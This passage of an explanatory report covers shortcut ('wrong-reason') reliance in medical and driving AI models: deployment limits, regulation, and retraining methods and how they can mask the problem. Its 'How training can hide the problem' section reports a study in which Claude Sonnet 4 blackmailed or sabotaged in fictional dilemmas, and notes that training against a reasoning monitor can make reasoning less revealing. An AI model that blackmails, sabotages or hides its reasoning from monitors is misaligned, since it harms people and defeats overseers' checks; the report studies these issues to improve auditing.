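A hospital can limit the model to conditions in which testers have shown that it works. This requires an outside test, or results for the particular kind of patient, with enough cases for a precise estimate. For the skin-lesion device, requiring staff to photograph lesions before marking them would remove most of the problem with almost no extra work. Limiting a collapsed-lung model to patients without chest drains would make things worse if those are the patients whose collapsed lungs it misses, so the hospital would first need to know its detection rate for them.

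Driverless vehicles already operate under restrictions of this kind. The European Commission's rules for approving them require the system to recognise when it reaches the limits of its approved conditions and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. These conditions include rain, snow, fog, light, road markings and type of road. But a system that relies on a shortcut can also fail within its approved conditions. For example, a car that stops at red lights only when the car ahead stops could run a red light on a dry road at noon if there is no car ahead.

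**Human review.** The hospital can send suspect cases to a clinician. In the first example, the model loses 90 correct answers per 1,000 cases to bad reasons. If a filter flags 80% of those cases and reviewers correct half of the flagged ones, the hospital recovers 36 answers and accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, minus any correct answers that reviewers wrongly overturn. The hospital needs to measure both the flagging rate and the correction rate. The filter should respond to the cue itself, such as ink in the photograph, rather than to low confidence, because a model that relies on a shortcut may be very confident. Given the results from Jabbour and colleagues, it would be optimistic to assume that reviewers will correct half the cases just because they can see an explanation. Having reviewers record their own diagnosis before they see the model's is a sensible precaution.

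The system can abstain from answering when a key input is missing. A partial-input test supports this option if the model keeps answering without the image or the vital signs. Separate software should check for missing inputs, because the models that Asadi and colleagues tested often described images they had not been given. Abstaining does not help when the model has the image but ignores it.

**Monitoring the cue.** Once a perturbation test has identified a shortcut, staff can track how often it still points to the right answer. The retained-accuracy formula gives the level at which to act:

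lowest acceptable *k* = [minimum accuracy ÷ *A* − (1 − *w*)*s*] ÷ *w*.

For the triage model with an 80% minimum, this threshold is 52% if the wrong-reason rate is 20%, and 63% if it is 26%. Using the higher rate therefore gives an earlier warning. Arrival records would show a change in ambulance policy within days, while a fall in accuracy might take months to confirm. However, staff can monitor only the cues they know about.

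**Withholding approval** is the right choice when the forecast at the upper end is worse than current practice and no other option would fix that, or when nobody can estimate *k* and the possible harm is severe. The milder options mostly don't work for self-driving, because a passenger can't review a decision to brake. Alpamayo-1.5 hit the stopped car in more than half of the hazard tests that required braking, and a developer would need much better results before removing the driver.

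### What regulators ask for

As of December 2026, none of the main rules and standards for medical AI or driverless cars sets a maximum wrong-reason rate, though they do address the reasons behind a system's decisions in different ways.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four criteria. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains them. The fourth is that the software must enable a clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that the software come with a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, and that it alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

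Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA notes that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Software that analyses medical images counts as a device however well its output is explained. So the skin, X-ray and emergency triage models discussed here would all come under FDA oversight.

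The criterion concerns what the clinician can review. It doesn't require proof that the stated basis determined the answer, so a sound but unfaithful rationale could satisfy it.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. They must be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and the people overseeing them must be able to guard against automation bias. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure, and the developer must state the system's accuracy. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and patients affected by triage decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so a hospital should check which of them already apply.

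The AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one of the two texts becomes binding in places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, while the other is a template that countries including the United States and China can choose to adopt. The binding text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

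Both texts require the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of the template set no quantitative performance requirements. The draft did require the system to "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. This comes close to requiring it to act for the right reasons, because a car that stops at a red light only because the traffic ahead has stopped has not responded to the light.

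Manufacturers will have considerable freedom in how they compare their vehicles with a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises draft guidance that favours no particular method, though manufacturers should explain the one they use. They must also monitor their vehicles after release and report safety problems to the authorities. This will catch a shortcut once it has caused incidents, but tracking the cue the shortcut relies on could give an earlier warning.

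The EU's existing rules for driverless vehicles come closest to setting a number. They require the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, drawing on accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, and allows other measures. This limit on outcomes can't replace a test of reasons before release, because by the rule of three a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show from driving alone that its vehicles meet the limit.

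UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also relies on a safety case and leaves the pass mark to the developer and assessor. A wrong-reason rate fits easily into a safety case. The developer might claim that a car stops for stationary vehicles on the roads where it will operate, and argue that it responds to the vehicle itself, without needing other traffic to slow down first. Paired scenes with and without the vehicle would provide the evidence, and the developer would report the upper end of the interval for the wrong-reason rate.

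## Lowering the rate by training without hiding it

If no restriction on use brings the forecast up to an acceptable level, the developer can try to retrain the model to rely less on the shortcut. The main methods differ in what people must supply: a mark on the irrelevant part of each picture, a group label for each case, an edited copy of each case, or a grade for each step of reasoning. Any of them can also lower the measured rate while the model still relies on the shortcut, which is called masking.

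### Penalising the irrelevant part of the picture

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the loss that grows when the model responds to features a person has marked as irrelevant:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (*A*ₙ_d × ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

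The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *p*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer *k* for picture *n*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. In the second term, *x*ₙ_d is the value of pixel *d*, and *A*ₙ_d is 1 if someone marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the outputs would shift if the pixel changed slightly, so if surgical ink is marked as irrelevant, this term penalises the model for each inky pixel it responds to. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ. In a toy test with two rules that each gave the right label, penalising the pixels behind one rule made the network learn the other.

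Marking the pictures takes the most work. The method also requires the cue to be in its own part of the image. Ink beside a mole is easy to mark, but a chest drain often lies across the collapsed lung, and scanner traces can cover the whole image.

The derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes. A model might barely respond to slightly paler ink but still change its answer when the ink is removed. A heat map based on the same derivatives would then fail to highlight the ink, so the auditor should test the result by removing it.

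### Giving more weight to cases where the shortcut fails

Suppose a training set has 1,000 chest X-rays: 400 collapsed lungs with a drain, 100 collapsed lungs without one, 50 healthy lungs with a drain and 450 without. A model that diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever it detects a drain gets 850 right. If the developer weights the four groups equally, each healthy lung with a drain counts five times and each collapsed lung without one counts two and a half times. The drain rule then scores 50%, so the model has to use other features to score higher.

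Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues described in 2019, concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst:

minimise, over the model's weights, the largest average loss of any group.

Sagawa and colleagues found that this does little for a network large enough to fit every training example, because its loss is then close to zero in every group. The developer also has to restrain the network, for example by stopping training early.

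Freezing the network and retraining only its last layer on a small balanced set takes less computation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that this is often enough, because ordinary training tends to learn the genuine features alongside the shortcut. The DenseNet that Kina and Petersen trained on drains had learned both. Adjusting its scores made it much better where the drain was misleading but worse where the drain was a correct clue, so a hospital that sees only the second kind of case will think the adjustment has made the model worse.

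All these methods need a label for the cue on every case used for rebalancing, so they address only the cues that somebody labelled. Brown and colleagues removed any detectable age shortcut from their chest X-ray models by balancing patients' ages, but this would not remove a shortcut based on the make of the scanner.

### Training on pairs

A developer can also train on pairs of cases that differ in one feature. In some pairs the cue changes, as when an editor erases the ink, and the answer should stay the same. In others the lesion changes, and the answer should change with it.

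Training needs both kinds, because a model can satisfy the first kind perfectly by ignoring the picture. Something close to this happened when Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma to give the same answer to reworded questions. Its answers became more consistent, but more of those consistent answers also stayed the same without the X-ray.

The driving model ReCogDrive is a more encouraging case. After Theodoridis and colleagues retrained it on scenes with inserted hazards, it produced safe paths far more often in their test with unedited photographs and a false speed. The model can't have improved just by recognising traces of editing, because the test photographs had none.

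### What happens when training rewards only the answer

Many recent models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct diagnosis reached by a shortcut scores the same as one reached by sound reasoning.

*Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar and colleagues, compares three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including one with no medical training and one rewarded for correct answers to questions with images from the PMC-VQA benchmark. Over 400 questions, the rewarded version was slightly more accurate than the one with no medical training (58.8%, compared with 56.5%), but randomly swapping the image changed only 39.8% of its answers, compared with 48.2% for the other.

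The results are clearer on 100 questions from PMC-VQA itself. Training raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the real image and from 29% to 48% with a blank grey one, so the model improved more at answering without the picture than with it. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy with a blank image didn't rise.

The third version's developers also rewarded only correct answers, but they trained it on medical questions without images. It was as sensitive to image swaps as the original (50.0%). Rewarding only correct answers is therefore probably not enough to weaken a model's use of images. The more likely cause is the combination of that reward with training questions whose wording gives away the answer, which suggests removing or fixing such questions before training.

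### Rewarding correct steps

The alternative is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, on school mathematics problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They reported that, among solutions with correct final answers, the share with at least one wrong step fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

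The two figures come from different models. The 14.0% belongs to PaLM-540B, an earlier Google model that other researchers had prompted with a few examples, while the 3.4% is for the best version of a 70-billion-parameter model that Uesato and colleagues trained. Comparing versions of that one model is fairer:

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Correct answers with a faulty step | Wrong answers |
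|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for answers only | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Rewarded for answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitated human solutions, then reinforcement | Reward model trained on answers | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitated human solutions, then reinforcement | Reward model trained on steps | 3.8% | 12.9% |

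A reward model is a second model that scores solutions. Surprisingly, the last two rows show that a reward model trained only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer did as well as one trained on people's grades for individual steps. Its scores agreed better with the step grades than with the answers it had learned from.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their problems. It's hard to reach the right whole number through bad arithmetic, so predicting whether an answer is right is nearly the same task as checking the steps. The result may not carry over to medical questions, because when a question has five options and wording that gives away the answer, a reward model could predict which option is right without checking the steps.

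The 3.4% is also imprecise. Two people graded 200 correct solutions, and the rate is 0% if both must object to a solution and 6.8% if one objection is enough. The method also took a lot of computation for the time, because the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem before the reward model picked one. These results are from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how current models reason.

### Step rewards in medicine

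In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to search for medical evidence and reason from it. Clinicians helped write a checklist, which the researchers reduced to 15 yes-or-no criteria under five headings: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. During training, an AI judge graded each step on the relevant criteria. Across seven sets of questions, the smaller model averaged 47.8% accuracy, compared with 41.0% when only answers earned a reward. The larger model averaged 61.2%, compared with 56.5%.

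The checklist scores rose as well, but the model had been rewarded for exactly those scores. Zhang and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps with this problem, although they did it for another purpose. They retrained the smaller model five times, each time leaving one heading out of the reward:

| Heading | Score before training | Score when rewarded | Score when left out of the reward |
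|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 82.3 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
| Acquire | 27.1 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| Appraise | 23.5 | 44.9 | 35.6 |
| Apply | 20.6 | 38.8 | 30.3 |
| Assess | 6.6 | 17.5 | 9.1 |

For acquiring, appraising and applying evidence, more than half of the improvement appeared even when nobody rewarded it, so the training did more than teach the model to meet particular criteria. For assessing the decision, more than three-quarters of the improvement disappeared without the reward. The model may have written reviews of the decision mainly because they earned a reward, or reviewing may be a skill that training on the other headings doesn't teach.

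This is a fairly weak test, since all five headings come from one checklist and rewarding correct answers may account for some of the gains. It also doesn't show whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without removing every unsupported claim. The method required an AI judge to grade every step of roughly 77,000 attempts for each model.

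In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about medical images by rewarding individual reasoning steps. They had noticed that answers were more often wrong when the reasoning went wrong early. When an answer is incorrect, their method penalises each bad step and multiplies the penalty by a factor that decreases from about 2.7 for the first step to 1 for the last. Early reasoning failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%.

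That large fall may overstate the improvement, because the researchers measured failures with the same criteria they used for the reward. Under those criteria, a sentence counts as valid if it only states the correct answer, so a model could improve its score by naming the diagnosis sooner. The extra penalty also applies only to wrong answers, because the researchers reasoned that small flaws did little harm when the answer was right. But a wrong-reason rate is meant to count flaws behind right answers, which lower the average step score in the reward but do not incur the extra penalty.

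Developers can also repair faulty reasoning and train on the result. In *MedEvo*, an AI auditor that can't see the official answer finds the first important mistake and gives a hint, and the model rewrites everything after that point. Training on the repaired reasoning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 65.6% to 69.1%. But the human reviewers found that some repairs weren't grounded in the image, so training on them would reinforce some ungrounded reasoning.

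A step reward can be no better than the model that grades the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the grader rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, the model may learn "to sound correct while becoming less reliable". The small grader trained for *MedPRMBench* caught nearly all altered numbers but only about half of the skipped prerequisites. Training on its grades would often fail to penalize a medical model for leaving out a kidney function check before a scan with contrast dye.

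### Driving models

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, tried to remove misleading associations from VAD, the planner that drove nearly as well with its cameras blanked. Suppose that in the training data other cars brake mostly at junctions. A planner may learn to slow down at junctions and react poorly to a car that brakes elsewhere. Their remedy is based on a standard formula from causal inference:

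P(path | do(scene)) = Σ_z P(path | scene, *z*) × P(*z*)

Here *z* is the context, such as being at a junction, and "do" means setting the scene by intervention instead of observing it. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall rather than by how often it occurs with that scene, so an association between braking and junctions no longer helps the planner.

Nobody has a complete list of contexts, so the researchers approximated one. They ran a trained VAD over all the training data and clustered its internal representations into 19 typical contexts. They then trained a new planner to estimate how much of each representation could be predicted from the context, and to subtract that part. The formula's guarantee holds only if the clusters capture the contexts that matter.

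The average path error on nuScenes fell from 0.74 m with the small version of VAD to 0.54 m, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%, with almost no loss of speed. On turns, where a habit of driving straight ahead does the most harm, the error fell from 1.07 m to 0.69 m.

When Tang and colleagues gave each planner a reported speed of zero, the error was 6.94 m for the original and 4.80 m for the new one. The new planner still relied heavily on the reported speed, though some of that reliance is legitimate. In closed-loop simulation, it completed 19.4% of routes successfully, compared with 14.2% for the original. Tang and colleagues did not add hazards that require braking, so their results can't show how often the new planner would fail to brake for them.

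Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute the problem to the recorded human paths that driving models imitate. Human drivers wander within the lane for reasons no camera could reveal, and a model trained to copy them can learn to associate those movements with unrelated things in the images. The researchers replaced points on the human path with nearby points on the lane's centre line, and penalised paths that would overlap the predicted positions of other road users. Their model succeeded on 48.6% of routes in the same closed-loop benchmark. Its design also differs from CausalVAD's in other ways, so the gap between their scores isn't a fair comparison of training methods. This approach also makes the planner depend on accurate detection of lanes and vehicles.

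A third approach trains the model to reason in writing about what would have prevented an accident. Oh and Lee (2026) tested it in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, using five small vision-language models and videos of real accidents and ordinary driving. They trained one version of each model to describe the scene and then choose to stop, slow down or keep going. They trained a second version to also write counterfactual reasoning before choosing, for instance that no accident would have happened if a certain car had stayed in its lane.

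With this training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B became more likely to report an accident but no better at telling whether there was one. It recognised 75.6% of accidents, up from 60.9%, but correctly recognised that there was no accident in only 32.6% of the other videos, down from 49.4%. The average of the two rates fell slightly, from 55.2% to 54.1%. A test on accident videos alone would have shown only the improvement.

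Oh and Lee then removed objects from the moments before a collision. If the model's decision rests on the cause of the accident, removing that cause should change the decision more often than removing something irrelevant. People who took the same test behaved this way. The model did not:

| What the researchers removed | Decisions changed, ordinary training | Decisions changed, counterfactual training |
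|---|---|---|
| The cause of the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| An irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| A patch of background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

Editing the background patch, as a control, changed about as many decisions as removing the cause did, so there's no sign that the training taught the model to pick out the cause. But a model that changes half its decisions after any edit is very unstable, and a small real effect could be lost in the noise.

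In normal driving, the versions with counterfactual training wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of videos, compared with 12% to 25% for the other versions. Further reinforcement learning didn't remove the bias. The models were small, so the result may not hold for larger systems, and Oh and Lee didn't test them driving in simulation. The result does show how a model can learn the language of causal reasoning while also becoming overly cautious, which looks like better judgement when the test contains many accidents.

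### How training can hide the problem

Training pushes a model towards whatever improves its score, and relying on better evidence is only one way to improve it. A model graded on its rationale can learn to write a better one without changing how it reaches its answer. A model trained on edited pictures can learn to recognise the editing, and one penalised for using ink marks in photos of moles may instead rely on the ruler that doctors place beside suspicious ones. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also make that reasoning reveal less about how the model reaches its answers.

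The clearest demonstration that a test result can improve without a wider improvement comes from outside medicine and driving. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work to reach its goal. It misbehaved in such ways in 22% of tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

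Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. They got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by training on conversations in which the model advises a person who faces a dilemma. These conversations looked much less like the test and produced the best overall result on the audits.

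Their percentages measure misconduct rather than wrong reasons, so they don't transfer to X-rays. The advice for developers probably does transfer. It is to train on material that differs from the test, include the reasons for the right answer, and judge the result by an audit not used in training.

*MedEvo* compares two ways of choosing new training material for a medical model. When the researchers chose it based on the model's errors on its training questions, accuracy on those questions rose from 63.2% to 78.0%, but accuracy on separate benchmarks fell from 65.6% to 64.0%. When they instead used errors on 5,000 questions kept out of training, training accuracy rose only to 71.0%, but benchmark accuracy reached 69.1%.

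### Telling a repair from masking

Before training starts, the developer should set aside a different type of test that measures reliance on the same shortcut, since held-out examples of the training test would share its weaknesses. If the model trains on pictures with the ink digitally erased, the withheld test could use photographs of the same moles taken before anyone marked them. The developer shouldn't use the withheld test to choose between training runs, because repeatedly picking the version that scores best has the same effect as training on the test, only more slowly. A project that needs regular feedback should withhold two tests and save one for the final audit.

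The developer can then test the method on a planted shortcut, where the right result is known. The developer trains one copy of the model on data in which a small mark usually accompanies the disease, and another on data in which the mark is equally common in sick and healthy patients. After the developer applies the method to the first copy, it should behave like the second on pictures of healthy patients with the mark and sick patients without it. If the training measure improves but behavior on these pictures doesn't, the method is hiding the problem. A planted shortcut may be easier to remove than a natural one, so a method that passes this test may still fail on natural shortcuts.

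After training, developers should test the model on data where the shortcut no longer works, such as X-rays from a clinic where patients haven't yet had a drain inserted. This check matters most to patients. It can miss a new shortcut that replaced the old one if the new one also works at that clinic, so testing at more than one site is better.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can alter the feature that represents the drain and measure how far the output moves, before and after the repair. If the output moves as much after the repair as before, the model probably still relies on the drain. Little movement is weaker evidence that the repair worked, since the model may represent the drain in more than one way. A probe is less informative than this test because it may still detect the drain after a successful repair.

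If the model writes rationales, new graders should read them, with old and new versions mixed and unlabelled. The AI judge that supplied the reward is the worst choice of grader, because training has selected for rationales that it scores highly. Some rationales should also go through the perturbation tests, since reading them can't show whether they are faithful.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a model detects 84% of collapsed lungs in the developer's test set, but many detections depend on chest drains in the images. The developer uses an editing program to erase drains from the training images and trains the model to give the same answer with and without them. To measure the model's reliance on drains, an auditor erases them in the same way from the images in a sample of 400 correct detections, counts how many detections are lost, and subtracts the number lost after a control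 edit. The auditor also repeats the test with an editing program that the developer never used.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections lost, first program (used in training) | 30% | 8% |
| Correct detections lost, second program (withheld) | 30% | 27% |
| Collapsed lungs detected in the developer's test set | 84% | 84% |
| Collapsed lungs detected at a clinic where nobody has a drain | 59% | 61% |

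The developer has removed nearly three-quarters of the problem, according to the first row. The improvement in the second row is three points. If each figure is treated as a simple percentage of a separate sample of 400, the true change could be anything from a fall of nine points to a rise of three. The two improvements differ by 19 points, with an interval of roughly 11 to 27, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

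The clinic results help show which row is right. If 8% of detections depended on the drain, the model should detect about 77% of collapsed lungs there (84% × 0.92). If 27% did, it should detect about 61%, which matches the observed result. With 200 collapsed lungs at the clinic, the interval around that result is about 54% to 68%, which excludes 77%. The model has most likely learned to recognise pictures from the first program and handles them differently.

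The auditor should still rule out a fault in the second program. If the program smudged the edge of the lung, even a model that ignored drains would lose detections. To check, the auditor could test the program's edited images on a copy of the model trained with drains equally common in both groups. If that copy lost only 2% of its detections, most of the 27% loss would be due to the original model's reliance on drains.

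If the withheld rate had fallen to 10% and detection at the clinic had risen to 75%, this would have shown that the training worked. If results on both editing tests had improved but detection at the clinic had stayed at 61%, the model might have switched to another sign of treatment, such as the dressing over the wound.

For now, the developer should report 27%, with an interval of about 23% to 32%, and the hospital should use the upper end in its forecast. The developer can add pictures from the second program to the training data and try again, but the next audit will then need a third test.
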